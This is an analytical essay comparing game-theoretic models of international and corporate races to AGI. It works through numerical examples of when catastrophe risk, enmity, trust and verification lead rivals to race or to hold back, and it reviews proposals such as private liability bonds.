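The models so far take the value of the prize as given, but a government must act on its belief about that value. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) break the case for racing into four beliefs: that a country could build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who that is, and that some rival is racing or probably will. They find versions of this view among the heads of AI companies and in Washington, where the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress in 2024 to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project.

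Taken literally, the belief in a decisive advantage makes the contest winner-take-all, so the loser gets nothing and enmity is 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the pro-racing view with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters. But that order doesn't follow from the four beliefs alone, because it also depends on how dangerous racing is.

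### A choice between racing and restraint

In a game with invented numbers, two states each decide whether to race or hold back. As in the 2013 model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − e and a disaster 0. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races alone wins 90 per cent of the time. The probability of disaster is zero if both hold back and d if either races, whoever wins.

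With enmity at 1, the states can expect these payoffs at two levels of danger:

| Enmity 1 | 20% risk from racing | 60% risk from racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| **One races alone** | racer 0.72, other 0.08 | racer 0.36, other 0.04 |
| **Both race** | 0.40 each | 0.20 each |

At a 20 per cent risk, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.40 each, when they could have had 0.50 each by holding back. At a 60 per cent risk, they face a trust dilemma. A state whose rival holds back does better by holding back too (0.50 against 0.36 for racing). It would still race against a rival that races, because the danger is there anyway and a state that holds back alone almost always loses.

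The change comes where racing alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint. With enmity at 1, that is where 0.9 × (1 − d) = 0.5, so racing against a restrained rival pays up to a 44 per cent risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 0.75 to each state and racing alone is worth 0.95 × (1 − d), so it pays only up to 21 per cent. In general, the cutoff is

d = 0.4e/(1 − 0.1e).

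A state that believes the winner takes all will therefore accept roughly twice as much risk as it would in a rivalry where the loser keeps half the value of winning. If racing carries a 30 per cent risk, two states that hold this belief will race even if they trust each other completely, while two states in the milder rivalry will not race if they trust each other.

The 90 per cent chance that a lone racer wins is a guess. If it were 70 per cent, the cutoffs would fall to 29 and 12 per cent.

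The game also assumes that the careful route is perfectly safe. Some advocates of racing disagree, arguing that researchers learn to control powerful systems mainly by working with them, so going slowly also delays safety research. The choice depends on how much danger racing adds. For example, if mutual restraint carried a 20 per cent risk of disaster, racing alone would be rational up to a total risk of 56 per cent at enmity 1 and 37 per cent at enmity 0.5.

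### A version with a fixed cost

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, present a game with the same structure in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first, which is worth A to that country and B to the other. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

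Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first instead of second is worth A − B. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to keep to the baseline, and the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

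They say that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs are higher than the first-mover advantage, but their formula sets a lower threshold. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the first country and 2 to the second, and x is 0.1. The first-mover advantage is 8, but restraint is stable once the cost exceeds 3.2, because accelerating adds only 40 percentage points to the chance of getting that advantage.

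The RAND condition gives the same cutoffs as the invented game if A is 1, B is 1 − e, and c is the loss a lone racer should expect from a disaster. But in the RAND game c is a fixed amount, so a country that thinks the prize is ten times larger will accept ten times the loss. In the invented game a disaster destroys everything, including the prize, so the cutoff can't rise above 44 per cent however much a government values winning.

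Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among the assumptions that future work could relax. The assumption may be reasonable for a mild catastrophe, since a country could suffer a bad accident and still keep its lead. It fits poorly with human extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from winning.

They also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If perceptions differ, the more confident government decides the outcome. Suppose enmity is 1 and one state puts the danger of racing at 30 per cent, while the other puts it at 60. The first races whatever its rival does. The second would have preferred mutual restraint, but it races too because the first will.

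### Does a second racer add danger?

In both games so far, a single racing state creates the full danger. A state whose rival is already racing therefore adds no danger by racing too, so mutual racing is always an equilibrium.

Abraham and colleagues point out that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In their payoffs, a country facing an accelerating rival would still gain (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too, but it would have to weigh that gain against the extra cost it adds. If the second racer adds exactly as much cost as the first, each country wants either to race or to hold back whatever its rival does, so the trust dilemma disappears.

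If the second country to race adds more harm than the first, each country may want to do the opposite of the other. Suppose racing brings a gain of 3.2, the first racer adds a harm of 2 and the second adds 4. A country would then race only if its rival held back. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Abraham and colleagues regard chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but that judgment depends on their assumption that each racer adds the same harm. Two hurried projects that watch each other and consider attacking each other might well be more than twice as dangerous as one.

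The table shows how much this assumption matters in the invented game. It gives the highest risk at which racing is rational under three accounts of where the danger comes from. In the second row, each racer separately causes a disaster with probability d. In the third, only the winner's system can cause one, as in the 2013 model.

| Where the danger comes from | e = 1, rival holds back | e = 1, rival races | e = 0.5, rival holds back | e = 0.5, rival races |
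|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One racer creates all of it** | 44% | any risk | 21% | any risk |
| **Each racer adds its own** | 44% | 80% | 21% | 27% |
| **Only the winner's system can fail** | 44% | 80% | 22% | 67% |

The cutoffs against a racing rival, which determine whether a state should ever hold back alone, change a great deal, while those against a restrained rival hardly change. With enmity at 0.5 and each racer adding its own danger, a state should not race once the risk passes 27 per cent, even if its rival is certain to. A government that says it has no choice but to race because the other side is racing is assuming either that its own project adds little danger or that defeat would be nearly as bad as disaster.

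### What restraint leads to

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Their printed table gives the payoffs for the last case in the opposite order, which would make cooperation each state's best choice whatever the other did, but the text makes the intended order clear.)

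A state can have reason to race or to hold back even if it cares only about its own survival and not about humanity as a whole. Suppose the United States thinks it could build superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state concerned only with its own survival would then build it, since 10 per cent is less than 20. If it became confident that the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent, it would hold back.

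Katzke and Futerman claim that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or domestic upheaval is enough to make both states prefer that neither develops superintelligence, and that a state will therefore hold back if it expects its rival to do so. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because both sides also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state must also prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. In the invented game, that requires a risk of 21 or 44 per cent, well above what "non-negligible" ordinarily suggests.

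The gap comes from different assumptions about what happens when both states hold back. In the invented game and the RAND game, restraint means developing the technology more carefully, and one state still wins. Each state therefore has an even chance of losing, which is a terrible prospect at enmity 1. In *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint means nobody builds superintelligence, and both states keep roughly what they have now.

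We can change the invented game to match. If nobody builds the technology unless a state races, a lone racer is sure to arrive first and gets 1 − d, while mutual restraint gives each state v, the value of the present situation. Racing alone is better than restraint only if the risk d is less than 1 − v. If the present is worth half as much as victory, the cutoff is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if the present is worth 0.9, and to 1 per cent if it is worth 0.99.

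This cutoff doesn't depend on enmity, or how terrible defeat would be, because holding back can't lead to defeat if the rival keeps its agreement to build nothing. Enmity matters only for a state that fears the rival will race after all. Much of the rhetoric about a decisive advantage is about the horror of losing, which is a reason to want assurance that a rival has stopped. To justify racing against a rival that really has stopped, a government would have to argue that winning is far better than the present.

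Katzke and Futerman answer this by assuming defensive realism, the theory that states mainly try to protect their survival and don't seek expansion for its own sake. Such a state, if secure, would gain little by dominating others, so v is close to 1 and a small risk is enough to deter it. Katzke and Futerman take this assumption from advocates of racing, who present racing as self-defence. But some of those advocates want more than safety. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". A government with that aim values the present less and will accept a larger risk to change it.

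If states think the winner will take everything, a treaty that only makes the race more careful leaves them with a strong reason to cheat. A treaty that stops the race removes that reason for any state that is satisfied with its present position and can be sure the others have stopped too.

### How the belief raises the danger

The invented game treats e and d as separate numbers, so a government could come to believe in a bigger prize without revising its view of the danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two beliefs are linked. A technology that gave its first owner complete military superiority would have to improve too quickly for any rival to keep up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrents, the weapons countries threaten to use in retaliation for an attack. Both properties also make racing more dangerous.

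Katzke and Futerman first discuss the danger of war. If a rival expects to lose its deterrent, it has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is complete, perhaps with cyber weapons or a limited strike that it hopes won't escalate. They see three ways a country might race without provoking an attack. Its rivals might not have noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race against. The project might be secret, but its energy use and construction would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety.

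Espionage could also narrow the gap, since a rival that steals the results can keep up while spending little. If a project is too secure to steal from, a rival may decide to bomb it. In the invented game, theft and bombing both reduce a lone racer's chance of winning. If they brought it down from 90 to 60 per cent, racing alone would be worthwhile only up to a 17 per cent risk at enmity 1. This may be the argument's most useful point, because it holds even for a government that thinks the technology is safe.

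The other two dangers concern the winner. A system able to overpower every military would be the worst system to lose control of, and its rapid improvement would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think this could end liberal democracy in the winning country.

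Of these, the concentration of power seems least likely to change a government's decision. Citizens would suffer from it, but the officials deciding whether to race might expect to hold that power. A model that treats a state as a single player with a single payoff can't represent this difference in interests.

The argument shows that d rises with e, but not that it rises past the cutoff. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so a reader who thinks it is only 5 per cent, even at great speed, need not agree that racing is self-defeating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the military advantage may be smaller than advocates suppose, which would lower e directly. The size of the advantage depends on what AI could do to an adversary's forces, which can't be worked out from the games.

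### When disaster is worse than defeat

A government can believe that the winner takes everything and still prefer being dominated to going extinct. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes this preference in its game between racing and a moratorium. As before, the winner's advantage, W, reaches 1 when the loser gets nothing, but a disaster now has a payoff of −C. C can exceed 1, in which case a disaster is further below defeat than victory is above it.

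*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, that pausing carries none, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. It bases the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimates for extinction are often around 5 per cent but whose estimates for bad outcomes in general are higher.

Racing raises a country's chance of winning, and each extra percentage point is worth W. It also exposes the country's own victories to a 15 per cent chance of falling from 1 to −C, a loss of 1 + C. A country whose rival has paused should therefore pause if

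C ≥ W × L × (1 − exp(−B))/0.15 − 1,

where L is its chance of losing when both countries make the same choice, and B is the boost from racing alone.

With two equal countries, a winner-take-all prize and little luck (σ = 0.1), a country that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time. A mutual pause is stable only if C is above 1.6, and a country will pause even while its rival races only if C is above 8.9. With more luck (σ = 0.2), racing alone wins only 68 per cent of the time, so the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

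The paper names four strategic worlds. Preemption is a race that neither country will leave, and Trust is a trust dilemma. In Subversion only the leader pauses, and in Safe Harmony both do. Solving its formulas for three sizes of lead shows where each one occurs:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Trust dilemma | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
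| **50%** | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| **73%** | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| **88%** | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Trust matters most between close rivals. When one country is far ahead, the problem is that the laggard is tempted to race. In the last row, racing against a leader that has paused raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If C is 2, the leader doesn't respond, because racing would put most of its victories at risk. Assuring the laggard that the leader will hold back doesn't help, because the laggard already knows this and races for that reason.

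The 2013 model's scale can express a disaster cost C above 1, although the paper presents such a cost as a departure from that model. Preferences stay the same if we add C to every payoff and divide by 1 + C. A disaster is then worth 0, a win 1, and a loss 1 − W/(1 + C), so enmity is W/(1 + C). When W is 1 and C is 1.6, enmity is 0.39. In the invented game, the cutoff for a 15 per cent risk is an enmity of 0.36. The two values are close, although the games make different assumptions about who causes the danger and how well racing works.

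The model makes the question clearer for a government convinced that the winner will take everything. Such a government should race if it thinks a disaster would be only slightly worse than subjugation, and it has reason to accept a mutual pause if it thinks a disaster would be much worse. The answer also depends on the assumed risk. With a 5 per cent risk, the threshold for two equal countries rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

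### How much trust is enough

In a trust dilemma, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is better if that likelihood is above one in nine. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

The one in nine comes from a table in which mutual cooperation is worth five times as much as racing alone. In the invented game, the confidence a state needs depends on how far the danger is above the cutoff:

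| Risk of disaster if anyone races | Confidence needed, enmity 1 | Confidence needed, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **25%** | no confidence is enough | 80% |
| **50%** | 80% | 27% |
| **75%** | 27% | 9% |
| **90%** | 9% | 3% |

Just above the cutoff, a state gains little from restraint and loses much if its rival cheats, so it must be nearly certain that the rival will comply. Imperfect inspections are enough only when racing is so dangerous that cheating would be nearly pointless. Belief in a winner-take-all prize raises the confidence a state needs, from 27 to 80 per cent when the risk is 50 per cent.

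Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about inspections for superintelligence in particular. They cite the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones, and when it isn't deeply integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and that nothing in the economy would yet depend on its results.

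That distinction is doubtful, because companies also build very large data centres for ordinary commercial models. An inspector could count the chips but might not be able to tell what they were training. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train with far less computing power.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. This objection holds for a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma a pause can work with the same payoffs if each side trusts the other.

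### When the choice repeats

Abraham and colleagues also let countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI, which happens with a fixed probability each round. Until then, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI. They examine a grim trigger strategy, in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, then both accelerate for good.

Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the first country and nothing to the second, x is 0.1 and acceleration costs 2. Played once, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because accelerating raises a country's expected prize by 4, which is more than the cost. Now suppose the game repeats until AGI arrives, and each country earns 1 per round when both keep to the baseline, 0.5 when both accelerate, and 1.5 when it accelerates alone. If neither country ever reacts to the other, restraint isn't stable, because accelerating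 gives a higher payoff both before AGI arrives and when it does. With the grim trigger, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50 per cent.

A round here is roughly the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond, so faster detection makes a pact stronger. A pact that holds while AGI seems distant may fail as AGI gets close, and the pact could weaken sooner if countries expect that failure. Abraham and colleagues note that in a prisoner's dilemma with a known, fixed number of rounds, both countries accelerate from the first round. They leave the case where the probability of AGI changes to future work.

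*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds that repeated play increases the incentive to compete. Philip Root starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each state sabotages the other. This is a purer positional contest than a race, because a state can improve its relative position by weakening its rival without building anything itself. Adding pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that come with breakthroughs in AGI also increases the incentive to compete.

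The two RAND results needn't contradict each other. In the first, repetition supports restraint because a country that has been cheated can still retaliate. A wonder weapon or a successful first strike could take that ability away. When Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, conditions for cooperation can appear. As in the simpler games, they appeared only when the model included a danger to both sides.

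*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes a pact designed to last. Developers register large training runs in advance, share their models with other members, and submit to random audits that detect 80 per cent of violations among those inspected. Members who break the rules lose access to the shared models within 72 hours. Members also gain from cooperating, because the pool of shared knowledge becomes more valuable as more developers contribute to it.

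The proof relies on a theorem for games in which every player can see what the others have done, but the audits miss a fifth of the violations they examine. Random selection leaves even more violations undetected. If inspectors audited one developer in ten each period, a cheat would face an 8 per cent chance of detection per period and would go unnoticed for about twelve periods on average, by which time a race could be over, according to the RAND calculation.

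Young's conditions also conflict when rivals compete for relative strength. In the model, the harm that each unit of a rival's capability does to a developer must be large enough to make exclusion from the pact a credible punishment, but small enough that members are willing to share what they know. For two governments that each believe the winner will dominate the other, this harm would probably exceed the upper limit, because sharing would give the rival the advantage they were afraid of losing.

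## Does the prospect of a shared catastrophe slow the race?

In the one-shot games, enough danger could deter a state from racing if it trusted its rival to hold back, but not always if its rival was already racing. Two recent models start from these cases. In one, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to what the rivals do, while in the other, enough danger can lead them to slow down without a treaty.

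### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

The finance researcher David Tan models two states that are ready to deploy AGI in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026. The state that deploys first pays a cost I and gets a prize worth V if the system works. The system causes a disaster with probability p, and a disaster costs each state D, whoever caused it. If a state waits, its rival deploys instead, with the same probability of disaster. When the winner takes everything, a state can expect

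(1 − p)V − pD − I from deploying first, and

−pD from waiting.

Both payoffs contain −pD, so it cancels when we compare them. Deploying first is better whenever

V > I/(1 − p),

whatever the value of D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

In one example, the prize is worth 30, deploying costs 10, and there is a 20 per cent risk of a disaster that costs each state 100. If its rival deploys, a state gets 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 by deploying and −20 by waiting. Both states would prefer that neither deployed, which would give each 0, but each deploys anyway because waiting while the other deploys is 14 points worse. If a disaster cost each state 1,000, the payoffs would be −186 and −200, and the difference would still be 14.

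Tan calls the range of prizes at which this happens the suicide region. It lies between the prize that makes deploying better than waiting and the larger prize that would make deploying better than a world where nobody deploys, which is (I + pD)/(1 − p). With the same cost and risk as before, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a disaster to each state | Each state deploys if V is above | Deploying beats nobody deploying if V is above | The two states gain overall if V is above |
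|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| **100** | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| **1,000** | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

The region widens as D grows because its upper edge rises while its lower edge stays fixed. When the disaster is worse, the states deploy in exactly the same cases as before, but more of those deployments leave them worse off. The last column is higher still because it includes the damage to both states, while the deploying state considers only its own.

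The probability of disaster restrains the states a little, because a system that fails wins no prize. When the risk rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the prize needed to make deploying worthwhile rises from 12.5 to 20, and at a 90 per cent risk it is 100. In the model, states therefore race despite a very likely catastrophe only if the prize is large enough. This qualifies the claim in the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, an article applying the argument to Washington and Beijing, that states will still race in that case.

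Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone, would not slow the race by itself. He assumes it would raise estimates of D, which cancels out. It would probably raise estimates of p as well, so it might have some effect even in his model.

The prospect of a shared catastrophe could also speed up the race. If a state believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, deploying first reduces the chance of disaster, and D returns to the comparison as a reason to hurry. If the state puts its own risk at 20 per cent and the rival's at 25, with D at 100, the threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If it puts the rival's risk at 30 per cent, the threshold falls to zero, so it would deploy a system with no other value to prevent the rival from deploying. Tan calls this advantage the saviour premium and attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic,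 OpenAI and xAI.

Conversely, by the same algebra, a state that puts its own risk at 25 per cent and its rival's at 20 per cent would not deploy for a prize below 20. Both states can believe they are the safer one, although at most one of them can be right.

### When waiting makes a difference

Tan compares his result with a nuclear standoff. If neither state strikes first, there is no disaster, so waiting has a payoff of 0 and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In his model of the AGI race, a state that holds back faces the same danger because its rival deploys anyway.

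Both conditions are assumptions. Let p₁ be the chance of disaster if a state deploys and p₀ the chance if it waits. The gain from deploying is then

(1 − p₁)V − I − (p₁ − p₀)D.

The size of the disaster, D, has no effect on the state's choice only if disaster is equally likely whether or not the state waits. If waiting lowers the risk at all, the prospect of a large enough disaster will deter the state from going ahead.

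Waiting lowers the risk if the rival might hold back too. In the example with a prize of 30 and a 20 per cent risk, a state should deploy when D is 100 only if it thinks its rival is more than 30 per cent likely to deploy if the state itself waits. This threshold rises to 93 per cent when D is 1,000 and 99.3 per cent when D is 10,000. When the catastrophe is very large, the argument that somebody else will do it anyway therefore justifies deployment only if the state is nearly certain that its rival will deploy.

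The formulas also give a defeat without a disaster a payoff of 0, the same as when nobody deploys, although Tan writes that the second state loses its sovereignty. If the payoff for defeat were −30, the required confidence at a D of 1,000 would fall from 93 to 83 per cent. Fear of defeat makes deploying more attractive, but the size of the disaster still affects the decision.

The assumption of a fixed danger is more plausible when there are more competitors. If each rival independently has an even chance of holding back, the chance that at least one deploys is 50 per cent with one rival and 94 per cent with four. At a D of 1,000, a state in this example would wait if it had one rival and deploy if it had four.

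Whether a rival holds back may also depend on what it sees others do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to AGI and find something like the suicide region, since firms in a crowded field race even though they expect it to leave them worse off. But according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's account of that research, if a firm could convincingly commit to developing more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them could gain. Tan considers a later stage, in which the race is under way and each state assumes its rival will accelerate.

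Waiting also lowers the risk if it gives the rival time to make its system safer. Tan assumes that the chance of disaster falls as safety research continues, but in his formula for waiting, the rival deploys at once. Suppose the rival needs another year, and a year's research cuts the risk from 20 to 15 per cent. With a prize of 30, a state should then let its rival win if D is above 280.

In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint lowers the risk somewhat, so the cost of a catastrophe would not cancel there.

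A rival's deployment can also provide information, though others can learn from its failure only if they survive it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. They also find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

The cancellation effect therefore describes the last moments of a race better than the years before it. Tan's discussion of inspections fits this reading. A leader that learned through monitoring that its rival was far from ready could take its time, but a laggard that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

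### Racing or pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can respond to each other by changing their development speeds at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard, or probability per unit of time, of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. This hazard can rise as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety, but in the simplest case it is a constant, h.

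A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it races and shrinks at a rate β when its rival races, and both effects are proportional to speed. The authors assume that α is greater than β, so each firm's profit grows at α − β when both race.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the safety threshold. They can both race, or they can both develop at speed g, which the authors call pacing. A profit that starts at 1 a year, grows at a rate k, and faces a discount rate r and a hazard h is worth 1/(r − k + h) today. When both firms pace, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard, so each firm is worth

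1/(r − g(α − β)).

When both race, profits grow at α − β and the hazard is h, so each is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + h).

Pacing is at least as good when

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth the firms get by racing together. They should accept the danger only if it is smaller than that growth. This condition does not depend on the discount rate.

For a numerical case, let α be 20 per cent a year, β 10 per cent, g one half and r 30 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh use the same proportions in one of their examples. Racing together adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so pacing is better if the hazard is at least 5 per cent a year. Each firm is worth four years of its current profit if both pace. The table compares this with racing:

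| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3% a year** | 4.00 | 4.35 | racing |
| **8% a year** | 4.00 | 3.57 | either |
| **12% a year** | 4.00 | 3.13 | pacing |

When the hazard is 3 per cent, pacing can't last. A firm that starts racing gets at least 4.35 even if its rival immediately races too.

In Tan's model, the firms face a trust dilemma when the hazard is 8 per cent. Both prefer pacing, and pacing lasts if each expects the other to answer a breach by racing. But if one firm expects its rival to race regardless, slowing down from a tie achieves nothing, because the rival pushes capabilities past the safety threshold anyway.

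The upper boundary of this region is (1 − g)α, or 10 per cent a year in the example. Above it, a firm with even a small lead should slow down although its rival keeps racing. As long as it stays ahead, its own speed determines the danger, so slowing to the pace of safety removes all the risk for a while. This lowers its growth rate by (1 − g)α, which is less than the hazard. Slowing down works here because, unlike in Tan's model, the rival can't create the danger until it catches up.

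Firms that are already above the threshold may no longer find it worthwhile to pause. In the example, tied firms facing a hazard of 8 per cent pause if safety needs less than about a year to catch up, and race forever if it needs longer. With a hazard of 12 per cent, they pause for up to 1.9 years. For longer pauses, the profit they would forgo and the danger they would face during the pause outweigh the benefit of being safe afterwards.

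Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth. If g rose from a half to three quarters, the two boundaries would halve, to 2.5 and 5 per cent. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progresses at a fixed rate that the firms can't change.

Firms may prefer pacing only when the danger is very large. The boundaries rise in proportion to α and β, and a successful AI firm may grow much faster than 20 per cent a year. If racing together tripled both firms' profits every year, their growth rate would be about 1.1. With g at one half, they would prefer pacing only if the hazard were at least 0.55 a year, a 42 per cent chance of disaster within a year. This example is exaggerated, since no firm can triple its profits forever, but it shows how much danger a fast-growing firm may accept if it counts only its own profits.

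### What positional profit does to the race

The gap between α and β shows how far profit depends on relative position. If β is close to α, a rival's progress takes away almost everything a firm's own progress adds, so profit is mostly positional. If β is close to zero, a firm profits from its own progress whatever its rival does. Keeping α at 20 per cent and g at one half, the boundaries are:

| Harm from a rival's progress (β) | Pacing can last if the hazard is above | Racing stops being an equilibrium above |
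|---|---|---|
| **1% a year** | 9.5% | 10% |
| **10% a year** | 5% | 10% |
| **19% a year** | 0.5% | 10% |

When profit is mostly positional, the firms gain almost nothing by racing together, so even a slight danger makes them prefer pacing. Frank makes the same point about two nations that would both be richer with fewer weapons. But β does not affect the upper boundary, because a firm whose rival races has the same reason to keep racing as before. The range of hazards in which either racing or pacing can last therefore widens.

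If military advantage is close to purely positional, competing states would nearly always do better by slowing down together, but they could still end up racing. Agreement on the danger would matter less than trust in each other.

### Capabilities that rivals can't see

In the setup so far, each firm sees what the other is doing and can respond at once, so neither benefits from breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh also examine a case in which a new AI model stays inside the firm that built it for a fixed time before the rival and the public can see it. The hidden model creates no profit or danger until the firm deploys it.

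A firm can then race in secret while its rival paces. If models stay hidden for a year and g is one half, the firm gains a lead of half a year of full-speed progress. The rival races once it finds out, but neither firm can exceed the maximum speed, so the rival never closes the gap. The temptation to break away therefore grows with the time models stay hidden.

In the numerical case, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about 11 months with a hazard of 6 per cent a year, two years at 7 per cent and three and a half years at 8 per cent. From 10 per cent upwards, pacing can survive any lag. These lags shrink as growth gets faster. If every rate in the example were ten times higher, three and a half years would become about four months.

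Pacing therefore depends on what firms reveal about their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Secrecy could make the one-shot races safer, but in those races competitors choose their safety level only once, so they can't reward a rival for being careful.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a harsher case, in which a firm that stops developing can never start again. The danger comes only from development and rises as the technology advances, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. With the growth rates used above, both firms would continue until the hazard reached 20 per cent a year, although both would be better off stopping together at 10 per cent. Neither stops early, because the other would continue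 alone to 20 per cent, leaving the first firm behind and still exposed to the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh find that racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Stopping then doesn't end the danger soon enough to be worthwhile, because the rival takes too long to follow. If firms learn sooner, both eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so they overshoot the limit.

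In an extension of the model, each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops racing. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection can make matters worse at intermediate levels of trust, because it lets a firm wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first. If both firms wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again, so improving inspections only modestly could do harm.

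### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh interpret their players as profit-maximizing firms and say only that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments should find pacing easier in one respect, because they presumably care about their citizens' lives as well as their own power. The firms in the model count a disaster only as the end of their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about harm to society.

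In other respects pacing should be harder for states. A firm in the model still earns something and can keep racing however far behind it falls, so it can always punish a rival for breaking away, but a state that had lost its ability to resist could not. If a secret lead were enough to disarm a rival, racing in response would come too late, and the contest would look more like Tan's winner-take-all race.

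Both firms also know the hazard and the position of the safety threshold, but two governments may disagree about them. In the numerical case, a government that estimated the hazard at 3 per cent a year would race, even if its rival estimated it at 8 per cent and wanted to pace.

### Making the first-mover prize smaller

If danger doesn't slow the race, changing the rewards might. Tan proposes a private liability, a sum that only the state or company deploying AGI would lose. The deployer would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond beforehand and get it back if the deployment was safe. Since the rival doesn't bear this loss, it doesn't cancel out.

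With a private liability of 2D, the deploying state's threshold rises to the level at which the two states gain overall. The liability is twice D because the deploying state must also account for the damage to its rival. In the example where D is 100, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5.

Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks liability would work best for severe but survivable accidents, and that a smaller sum would still help. His practical proposal would need less money than his formula. In the formula, the state loses its money only if the system fails, which happens 20 per cent of the time in the example. In the proposal, it forfeits the money whenever it deploys without a safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. A certain loss of 40 has the same expected cost as a 20 per cent chance of losing 200, so 40 would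 be enough.

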